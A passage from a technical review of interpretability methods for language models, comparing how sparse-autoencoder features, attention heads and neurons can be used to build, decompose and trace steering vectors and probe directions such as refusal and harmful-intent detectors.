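Here $\bar e^+$ and $\bar e^-$ are the SAE's average reconstruction errors on the two classes, and the fitted direction is the sum without these errors. The decoder bias cancels. Coefficients can be negative, which solves the problem with the corrigibility vector because feature 14004 gets a large negative coefficient and feature 3517 gets one near zero.

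The drawback is that there are now two reconstruction errors, which cancel only if they are the same for both classes. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss much of the direction. Suppose the class means have length 100 and are 10 apart, and the average error in each class has length 20. The SAE then leaves only 4% of each mean's squared length unexplained. But if the two average errors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, their difference has length 4.9, and its squared length is 24% of that of $\Delta\mu$.

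*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a version for models that control robots. The researchers train a separate SAE for each task, sort the codes by the outcome of the robot's attempt, and keep only selected features in the difference. They then scale the decoded vector to length 1. They try a wider range of strengths than for the plain difference in means, because a sum of relatively few decoder vectors may need a different strength.

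He, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compare codes in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, but they use only features that are active in one class and never in the other. While the model runs, they raise the features specific to the positive prompts, set those specific to the negative prompts to zero, and decode the result. They tested this on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with 200 prompts per topic. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 94% to 100%, and a truthfulness score rose from 0.867 to 0.973. Adding the difference in means instead gave 99% and 0.947, and increased grammar errors more.

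The advantage in refusals is two prompts. Setting a feature to zero also subtracts a different amount from every activation, so there is no fixed direction to trace. The decoded code replaces the original activation, so the model loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and this loss alone could change the model's behaviour. Decoding unedited codes would show how large that effect is.

### Denoised concept vectors

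In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the activations before computing the direction. They rank SAE features by the gap between class averages relative to the variation within classes. They multiply the activations of the top $k$ features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, decode, and add back the SAE's original error. They then compute the direction from the altered activations, using either a trained probe or a difference in means.

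For the difference in means, the whole procedure reduces to one line, because everything apart from the top $k$ features stays as it was:

$$\Delta\mu' = \Delta\mu + (m-1)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} (\bar a_i^+ - \bar a_i^-)\, d_i$$

"Denoising" adds a large multiple of the subtracted codes to the original vector and removes nothing from it. As $m$ grows, the result approaches the direction that code subtraction would give with only the top $k$ features.

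Zhao and colleagues measured success as the increase in desired answers on 50 test prompts. Averaged over six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, this increase went from 19% to 26% for the difference in means and from 10% to 19% for the probe. The gains were smaller in Gemma 2 2B, from 9% to 10% and from 7% to 10% respectively. On Llama, the researchers tried up to 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$, settings that the original vectors don't have. If they reported the best combination for each concept, some of the gain would come from the search.

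The method also did well in a later test. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used it to make the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B ask seven types of question, such as questions about causes or evidence, without naming the type in the prompt. Averaged over the types, it produced the right type 86% of the time at layer 20 and 88% at layer 31. Asking for the type in the prompt reached 82%, and Morise's own SAE-based method reached 87% and 95%. The test didn't include the plain difference in means, so it doesn't show whether the denoising helped.

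### Training the probe on features

A second construction makes the probe read the SAE's features instead of the raw activation. One encodes the labelled activations, trains a linear probe on the codes, and uses its weights $\gamma_i$ as coefficients of the decoder vectors:

$$s = \sum_i \gamma_i\, a_i, \qquad v = \sum_i \gamma_i\, d_i$$

The first expression is the probe's score without its constant term, and the second is the decoded direction, which is built from dictionary vectors.

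*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) applied this to Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap trained nine SAEs and built directions for five traits of AI agents, using pairs of prompts that called for more or less of each trait. Yap then tested the model in 50 scenarios where it could ask the user for help or use tools such as web search and code execution. At strength 2, the autonomy vector lowered questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

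The probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness came from the same SAE at layer 21. They predicted their labels almost equally well on held-out pairs, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.795 for risk and 0.792 for tool use. The two decoded vectors were nearly perpendicular. At strength 3, the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario, most of them web searches. The risk vector mainly stopped the model from acting. The model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the behaviour but plays no part in causing it.

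That conclusion is probably too strong. Yap reports no increase in other tool calls for the risk vector, but the comparison across traits shows an increase of 0.26 standard deviations at strength 2, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector. With 50 scenarios, each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 either way.

The difference between filters and patterns offers another explanation. Yap's probe uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights, so its weights have the form

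$$\gamma \propto (\Sigma_a + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-)$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of the codes and $\lambda$ depends on the penalty. With a very large $\lambda$, decoding these weights gives the same direction as subtracting the codes. With a small one, the weights are a filter and may include features whose only role is to cancel noise, and decoding doesn't turn a filter into a pattern. Yap chose the penalty that predicted best, but in Sadeghi and Becker's tests steering worked best with a much larger one. Steering with the subtracted codes for risk calibration would test this explanation. Yap names the lack of any comparison with a difference in means as a limitation.

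Building a direction from dictionary vectors also doesn't make it sparse. The autonomy vector needed 48 features to account for half of its squared length and 228 for 90%. The tool-use vector needed 113 and 462. Yap calls this extremely sparse because the dictionary has 16,384 features. But by the chance formula given earlier, a step-by-step search through a random dictionary of this size would need only about 73 features for half of any direction in this model and about 242 for 90%. Yap's counts come from the probe's own weights, so a fresh search might find shorter lists, but these are too long to read.

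The decoded vector also doesn't reproduce the probe's score, which is a problem for anyone who wants to trace the probe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the dictionary vectors were $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation $(3, 4)$ had the code $(0, 5)$. A probe that gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 0 scores this activation 0, but its decoded direction is $d_1$, whose dot product with the activation is 3. So the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the decoded direction detects anything.

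### Training a dictionary on differences

The third construction replaces the general SAE with one trained on differences between activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the theoretical case for it. If two descriptions of a pair of glasses share the shape but differ in colour and material, the difference between their activations should involve fewer concepts than either activation does, and so be easier to split into parts. The paper's autoencoder has no threshold, so its codes can be negative.

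Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned features match the concepts that really change, except in order and scale. Only one of the several equally good lists for a vector would then be correct. The conditions are demanding. Concepts must add up linearly in the activation, and no more of them can vary than the activation has dimensions. The pairs must be varied enough to tell every concept from the others, so no two concepts can always change together. The sparsity limit must also equal the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for real text.

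Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, apply the idea to steering vectors:

1. Collect the activations of all response tokens in a positive and a negative dataset.
2. Within each batch, pair every positive activation with the negative one closest to it in cosine. The aim is to match similar tokens, so that subtraction removes what the tokens have in common and leaves the difference in context.
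3. Subtract, and train an SAE with only 16 features, of which about 4 are active at a time, on the differences.
4. Steer the model with each feature's decoder vector, and have a language model describe what changed.
5. Keep the vectors that are relevant, distinct and accurately described, again as judged by language models.

The decoder has no bias, and the researchers don't subtract the average from the training data, so every reconstruction is a sum of decoder vectors with nonnegative coefficients. A bias could absorb the average difference, which is close to the concept direction they want to decompose.

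The researchers tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at half and three-quarters of each model's depth. One pair of datasets contrasted medical questions with general instructions, and the other unsafe responses with safe ones. The medical direction split into parts such as cell signalling, disease, treatment and research studies. To measure consistency, the researchers steered the model with one vector on 128 instructions and had a language model name the main new concept in each answer. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of those names. A higher average means that the vector's effect is more similar across instructions.

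The table compares the difference in means with the SAE's vectors and two controls. One control, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. The other, the random control, uses 16 individual differences from the training data. The numbers in brackets show how many vectors passed step 5.

| Data, model and depth | Difference in means | SAE | SVD | Random |
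|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen, half | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Medical, Qwen, three-quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Medical, Llama, half | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Medical, Llama, three-quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |
| Safety, Qwen, half | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.384 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
| Safety, Qwen, three-quarters | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.446 (4) | 0.230 (1) |
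| Safety, Llama, half | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.373 (4) | 0.276 (2) |
| Safety, Llama, three-quarters | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | 0.385 (1) | none |

The SAE's vectors beat the difference in means in seven of the eight cases. Some of this advantage comes from the filtering, which favours vectors with consistent effects. Even random differences that survived it usually beat the difference in means. SVD scored higher than the SAE in five cases, so a direction can be split into consistent parts without a sparse dictionary. But the SAE produced more usable vectors (36, against 29 for SVD and 13 for random selection), and enlarging it gave finer concepts. On the safety data for Qwen, increasing the number of features from 16 to 128 raised the number of surviving vectors from 7 to 33 for the SAE, and from 7 to 11 for SVD.

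The number of parts therefore also depends on the size of the dictionary. A second random seed gave broadly similar concepts but not the same set, and Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim their decomposition is the only correct one.

The trained SAEs reconstructed the difference in means with a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97, using 9 to 14 of the 16 features. These reconstructions cover 88–94% of the vector's squared length, whereas 16 random vectors would cover less than 1%. Some of this coverage is expected, because the SAEs learned from differences whose average lies close to this vector. Coverage alone also doesn't show that the features explain the vector, since a dictionary containing only the difference in means would cover 100% of it.

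The safety experiment gives better evidence that the parts are meaningful. Some parts of the "unsafe" direction corresponded to declining a request, which is roughly the opposite of the label. Removing such a part at the middle layers clearly changed the model's behaviour, but removing it at later layers had little effect. A difference in means can therefore contain components that work against each other.

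### Is it still the same direction?

The main objection to all three constructions is that the new direction may differ from the one people use. If a company monitors a model with a toxicity probe, a graph of a different toxicity direction may not explain why the monitor raised an alarm. Three comparisons would help: the cosine between the two directions, how well each classifies the same texts, and how each affects the model's output when researchers steer with it. None of the four steering studies reports all three comparisons.

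| Study | Cosine with the original | Classification | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No fixed vector to compare | None | Against the difference in means |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | None | Against the original probe and difference in means |
| Yap | None | Fit of the feature probe only | Against no steering |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | 0.94–0.97 for the full reconstruction | None | Consistency, against the difference in means |

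Hiramatsu and colleagues report the cosine for all the active features together. Only 2 to 7 of these features passed the filter in each case, and those alone could cover a much smaller share of the direction.

Steering results are the most common comparison, but they are the weakest evidence of whether two directions are the same. A new vector that steers better than the old one, as the denoised vectors usually did, must differ from it in some way that affects steering. The features in a good steering vector may not even represent the concept. Of the ten most influential features in a safety vector that Morise designed, six responded to general phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

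Reporting how often two probes agree on individual texts would be more useful than reporting that they are equally accurate. Two probes that are each wrong on 5% of texts can disagree on 10% of them, and those may be the cases that someone wants to explain.

The objection no longer applies if the fitted direction replaces the original. A company that can choose its monitor could start with a probe trained on features, and then the only drawback would be any loss of accuracy.

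### Getting a graph from a fitted direction

For a probe trained on SAE features, the best target is the score $s$ itself, not the decoded direction. On one prompt, this score is linear in the activation, and the vector to insert in the edge formula is a weighted sum of the active features' encoder vectors $u_i$:

$$t(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \gamma_i\, u_i$$

The edges into this target sum to the probe's score, apart from constants. The vector changes between prompts because different features are active, but that doesn't matter for an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt.

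A dictionary of differences is harder to trace. Its features respond to the difference between two activations, so they have no value on a single prompt, and they come with no transcoder to show how the model computes them. Part of this can be fixed. A graph can start from any linear direction, as Palit and colleagues showed, so researchers can trace a feature's encoder vector on both texts of a pair. Before its threshold, the feature's value is

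$$u_i^\top(x^+ - x^-) + b_i = u_i^\top x^+ - u_i^\top x^- + b_i$$

Subtracting the second graph's edges from the first's therefore decomposes it exactly. This works best for pairs with nearly the same wording. Nearest neighbours can come from unrelated texts, whose graphs may share few nodes. The nodes still come from a general transcoder, so a better-fitting direction doesn't shrink the error nodes.

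A dictionary of differences does have its own attribution graph in one setting. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version fine-tuned to reason at length in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. At each layer, they kept the original model's MLP and trained a transcoder to add what fine-tuning had changed. These transcoders take the activation on a single prompt as input, so their features can be nodes in an attribution graph. They needed only 0.1 to 10 active features per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical dictionary, because a change to a computation is simpler than the whole computation.

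Hu and colleagues used the graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these features more than halved the length of the model's answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method might suit a direction found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. But it doesn't apply to an ordinary toxicity probe, because toxic and harmless texts pass through the same MLPs, so there is no change in the computation to learn.

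## Tracing a direction without a sparse dictionary

A graph of a concept direction doesn't have to use a dictionary at all. Attention heads, MLPs and neurons are the model's own parts, so a graph built from them has no reconstruction error and no error nodes, and nobody has to train anything to build it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score of a concept direction $w$ that reads it before layer $\ell$ splits exactly:

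$$w^\top x = w^\top x^{0} + \sum_{b<\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} w^\top a_{b,h} + w^\top m_b\Big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding, $a_{b,h}$ is what head $h$ at layer $b$ adds to the residual stream, and $m_b$ is what that layer's MLP adds. One can split $m_b$ further among the MLP's neurons, each of which writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation.

### Which parts write the direction

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) split difference-in-means vectors this way. They built each vector from pairs of stories written by a language model, one showing a concept such as honesty and the other its opposite. For each layer, they took the difference between its average outputs on the two sets of stories. These differences added up to the vector within 1%.

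Across 259 pairs of concepts in Qwen3-8B, the typical MLP in layers 9 to 18 wrote against the vector's end-of-model direction. From layer 19 on, the MLPs wrote along it. In Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, this switch came within one layer of the layer where steering expressed the concept most strongly.

The middle MLPs shrink other directions as well as the concept direction, so the shrinkage doesn't show that they suppress the concept specifically. At layer 10, they shrank the concept direction by 9.8% and the direction for the situation that both stories share by 9.6%. Random directions shrank even more.

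*From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) identifies the attention heads involved in a concept by ranking heads by the average cosine similarity between their output and the concept vector. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, five stood out for each of four concepts. All five heads for "French" were in the second half of the model, and the heads were in the same places before and after instruction tuning.

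Cosine doesn't account for the length of a head's output, though. A head whose output has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 adds 3 points to the score of a unit-length probe, while a head with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.9 but ranks higher by cosine. The dot product is therefore the better measure for explaining a score. Both measures also attribute a signal only to the last component that writes it, so if a head copies a signal from an earlier MLP, the whole contribution is attributed to the head.

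### What a steering vector changes downstream

The split above traces what writes a direction, as do the probe-targeted feature graphs of Palit and colleagues. Tracing a steering vector instead means finding what it changes downstream. The parts of the model that react to the vector may not be the ones that normally produce it.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces these downstream effects for vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. The nodes in its graph are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node's output to a later node's input, with separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values.

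They adapted a method called attribution patching. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. Doing this for every edge is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. The two runs usually have different prompts, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. Cheng and colleagues instead compared a steered and an unsteered run on the same text:

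$$I(u \to v) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}})^\top\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\, m\big(H_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{i}{T}\,\alpha S\big)}{\partial v}$$

The first factor is the change in node $u$'s output. The second is the gradient at the input of node $v$, averaged over $T = 10$ steering strengths between zero and $\alpha$. $H_{\text{base}}$ contains the unsteered activations at the steering layer, and $S$ is the steering vector repeated at every token. The target $m$ is the logit of the token the steered model prefers minus the logit of the token the unsteered model prefers.

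Refusals run over many tokens, so comparing predictions for one next token isn't enough. Cheng and colleagues fed the model complete steered responses, calculated the edge scores at every position where the two runs' most likely tokens differed, and averaged the scores over positions and responses. They did the same with unsteered responses.

To test the resulting circuits, they steered the real model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. The table shows how many edges recovered 85% of the effect on $m$.

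| Model | Edges from the steering layer on | Edges needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The remaining edges recovered almost nothing on their own. This is good evidence that a limited part of the network carries the effect, but even 900 edges are too many to read. The prompts used to find and test the circuits came from the same two sets, so the circuits may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

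#### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors in Gemma and Llama. One was a difference in means, one came from training on examples of desired responses, and one came from training the model to prefer desired responses over undesired ones. Their pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42, so no vector accounts for more than 18% of another's squared length. Yet about 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others.

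Two steering vectors could decompose into very different dictionary features and still act through much the same circuit edges.

The overlap may not be specific to refusal, the only concept Cheng and colleagues studied. Edges that carry a lot of information from the steering layer to the output could rank highly for any vector. Their control was a random circuit twice the size, which recovered less than 10% of the effect, but random edges rarely form complete paths. A vector for an unrelated concept, added at the same layer, would be a much better control.

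#### Where heads attend and what they copy

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. Cheng and colleagues interfered with each part during steering and measured how much of the effect on refusals disappeared. They averaged the results over the three models and two sets of prompts.

| Intervention | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Hold attention scores at their unsteered values | 8.83% |
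| Hold value vectors at their unsteered values | 64.00% |
| Subtract the steering vector from the inputs to the values | 47.00% |
| Subtract the steering vector from the MLP inputs | 45.17% |

Holding attention scores fixed caused a loss of 3% to 15%, so refusal steering works mainly by changing what heads copy rather than where they attend. This is encouraging for attribution graphs, which also hold attention patterns fixed.

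In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found something similar for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They added a vector before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and varied which parts of that layer received it. Bypassing attention kept over half of the accuracy gain. Feeding the vector only to the values of one head gave the full gain, while feeding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, bypassing attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

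These results may not hold for every concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that, for every concept tested, each model had at least one head whose queries, keys and values all align with the concept's direction. Such a head attends more strongly between tokens that both carry the concept, so adding the direction to some tokens but not others could change where it attends.

Not every steering effect depends on a few heads. *Steering Awareness* (2025) examines a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to report when someone has injected a vector. Removing heads hardly changed how often the model reported an injection. Adding the original vector directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.33, while adding an estimate of what the vector normally becomes by that layer gave 0.50, about the same as ordinary steering. The layers between the usual injection point and layer 41 must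 therefore transform the vector, but no small group of heads is essential to this.

### Reading what the heads write

Cheng and colleagues also worked out what each head writes in direct response to a steering vector. Before a head reads the residual stream, the model divides each activation by its root mean square $r_j$ and multiplies it elementwise by learned weights $\gamma$. The head then averages over positions $j$ using its attention weights $A_{tj}$, and a matrix $W_{OV}^h$ turns the result into the head's output. If the vector $s$ is the same at every position, its part of the output at position $t$ is

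$$\sum_j A_{tj}\,\frac{\alpha\,(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}^h}{r_j} = \Big(\alpha\sum_j \frac{A_{tj}}{r_j}\Big)\,(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}^h$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the prompt affects how strongly the head writes this part but not its direction. Cheng and colleagues call $(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}^h$ the steering value vector of head $h$. It covers only the direct effect of $s$, not the effects that pass through earlier heads and MLPs. The interventions above suggest that the direct effect accounts for about 73% of steering's effect through the values.

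To interpret these vectors, the researchers multiplied them by the unembedding matrix and looked at which tokens scored highest. One of Gemma's trained refusal vectors was unreadable by this method, with top tokens such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". But its steering value vector for head 1 of layer 16 had top tokens such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and nearly all of the top 20 fit that theme.

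Other heads are less clear. For head 7 of layer 17, the researchers show "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list also contains "ciudad", "städ" and "jButton". The sum over all heads for this vector is mostly symbols and code fragments.

The readable words may also come partly from the head rather than the steering vector. A head can write only within a small subspace, so head 1 of layer 16 might produce words about prohibition for many different inputs. That it did so for all three refusal vectors also fits this explanation. Putting random vectors and vectors for other concepts through the same head would show how much of the meaning comes from the steering vector.

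### Circuits of neurons

An MLP is a large node that does many things at once, so a finer graph needs neurons as its nodes. In 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* introduced transcoders for circuit tracing and gave the usual objection to using neurons, which is that interpretable features combine so many of them that the circuit would be intractably large.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong units by treating each dimension of the MLP's output as a neuron. They instead use the MLP's hidden activations, before the output matrix mixes them.

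The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences where the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept the highest-scoring units, replaced the others with their average activations, and measured how well the model still preferred the correct verb. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which is roughly the number of features needed from an SAE trained on MLP outputs. The comparison was fair to the SAEs because their circuits could include error terms as nodes. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar.

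The scoring method, RelP, multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient from a simplified backward pass. This pass treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, as attribution graphs do, and also linearises the MLP's activation function. Llama's MLPs also multiply two signals, which would make RelP double-count their contributions. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$. RelP halves the gradient so that the contributions sum to 6.

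A neuron graph has no reconstruction error, but it still involves approximations. Giving each signal half of the product is a convention, and a neuron's contribution doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing it. Arora and colleagues therefore tested their circuits in the original model.

A small set of neurons can still form a complicated graph. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. The tests left attention running normally, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. The researchers also compared neurons with SAE features, not with the transcoder features that most attribution graphs use.

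Their targets were logits, but replacing the logit with $w^\top x$ would give a neuron graph for a probe score.

#### The difficulty of naming neurons

The main drawback is that neurons are harder to label than dictionary features, because many serve several purposes. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 of Llama has a negative activation on plural subjects in English and a positive activation on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". A useful label would have to specify the sign of the activation as well as the neuron.

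Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. This shows that some neurons have clear roles, but the six groups leave out more than 90% of the circuit.

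*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and naming. It groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and have similar effects on the output. A language model then proposes labels, and a second model predicts the group's behaviour from each label. On eight hand-picked groups, the automatic labels predicted responses to input tokens about as well as an expert's labels (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78) and predicted effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). However, the automatic method had 20 attempts per label.

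Finding good groups is harder. With 64 groups, ADAG scored 0.19 on a standard measure of how distinct groups are, where 1 is the maximum and 0 means they overlap. Some groups still had clear effects. Removing one related to Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

### Checking a dictionary graph

A component graph is most useful for checking a dictionary graph of the same probe score, prompt, layer and token position. Suppose one MLP adds 4 points to a toxicity score. In a graph built with single-layer transcoders, features account for 1 of these points, and the trace of the other 3 stops at the error node. But the MLP's neurons account for all 4 points, and researchers can trace all 4 further back. If the important neurons depend on an insult while the features depend on punctuation, the dictionary graph has missed the main reason for the score.

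Comparing totals wouldn't reveal this. The error node makes up any difference, so the two graphs agree on the MLP's 4 points however poor the dictionary is. There is also no unique way to divide the error node's 3 points among the neurons, because the neurons account for the MLP's whole output, not just the part the features missed.

Edges between features often pass through attention heads that the dictionary graph doesn't show, so researchers can also check the graph by intervening on heads. If most of an important edge passes through one head, they can replace that head's output with its output on a harmless paraphrase and see whether the score falls as the graph predicts. If the tokens line up, they can also run the model on the toxic sentence with the attention patterns from the paraphrase. A large change in the score would mean the graph leaves out something important about where the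 model attends.

None of these checks can confirm a feature's label. The neurons and a feature labelled "hostility" might both trace back to the same insult, but that would also happen if the feature responded only to swear words.

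## What trained dictionaries leave out, and what the error contains

The choice among the four approaches depends first on whether a general-purpose dictionary contains the concept. If it doesn't, researchers need either a dictionary trained for the concept or a method that doesn't use a dictionary.

No published study appears to report how much of a probe's score comes from error nodes. The available evidence is indirect: tests of how well SAE features can replace a probe, and studies of SAE reconstruction errors. Most of it concerns SAEs trained on the residual stream, but the error nodes in a typical attribution graph come from transcoders, whose errors may behave differently.

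### One refusal direction, two dictionaries

Refusal is the clearest case of a missing concept. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings, but one was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

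The refusal direction was the difference between the mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, measured at the last token. To see how much of it each dictionary preserved, the researchers reconstructed these activations with each SAE and took the difference again. The chat SAE's reconstructed direction was much closer to the original.

They then approximated the direction with a few features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless instructions, took the top $k$ decoder vectors, and fitted new coefficients by regression. It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

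The usual measure of reconstruction quality gives little warning of this:

| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chat text | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

On chat text, the web SAE explains only about 6 percentage points less of the variance than the chat SAE. A single direction accounts for only a tiny part of that variance.

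The SAEs' top features also differ in how well they fit the concept. The chat SAE's two strongest features are active on the formatting tokens just before a refusal. Its third has a negative coefficient and is active at the end of harmless instructions. The web SAE's strongest feature is often active at the end of the assistant's answer, and its second responds to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

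Kissane and colleagues suggest that frequency explains the difference. Web text often mentions harm but rarely contains instructions to do something harmful, so a dictionary of this size is unlikely to learn a feature for such instructions. The web SAE's most refusal-like feature activates on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occur.

If this explanation is right, an error node can carry a concept that the dictionary didn't learn because training rewarded it too little. But the experiment doesn't show how a refusal probe's score would divide between error nodes and a long list of weakly related features. It also covers only one small model, with one SAE per dataset and an older SAE design.

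### Probes on activations, on features and on reconstructions

Probes for harmful intent gave a similar result in a larger model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests from users. They expected probes built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because such probes would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals).

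An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these prompts, meaning that a random harmful prompt had a 99.9% chance of outscoring a random harmless one. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

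The more informative test for tracing used a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with all features included. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error therefore contained some information about harmful intent, and this information mattered more for prompts unlike the training data, which may well be the ones whose scores someone wants to explain.

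Smith and colleagues trained a new probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which could use whatever related information remained. The original probe's direction might depend more heavily on the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the small loss on familiar prompts doesn't show that errors contribute little to the original probe's score.

They suspect that the weak results have several causes. Harmful intent may combine so many simpler concepts that even a perfect dictionary would need many features to represent it. The dictionary may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. A graph with the ordinary probe as its target could help separate these explanations. If harmful intent combines many concepts that the dictionary contains, the probe's score comes through many small edges from features, whereas if the dictionary lacks some directions, much of the score comes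 from error nodes.

Feature probes are also weak on tasks other than detecting harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and basketball players. The probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the classes.

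For each task, the best method was chosen on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. SAE probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also gave no average improvement when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the tasks.

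The same paper reports a higher win rate for SAE probes, but it depends heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that could use each feature's maximum over all tokens won 19.6% of the time against probes that saw only the last token. The rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

A dictionary can seem to contain a concept that it covers only in part. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it doesn't activate on the French phrase at all. An ordinary probe performed better on the French prompts. In a graph of that probe's score on a French prompt, the "living room" feature would be absent, so the signal would have to come from other features, error nodes or embeddings.

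*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports similarly uneven results for detecting whether a question can be answered from the information given. Probes on Gemma 2's residual stream outperformed SAE features within each domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

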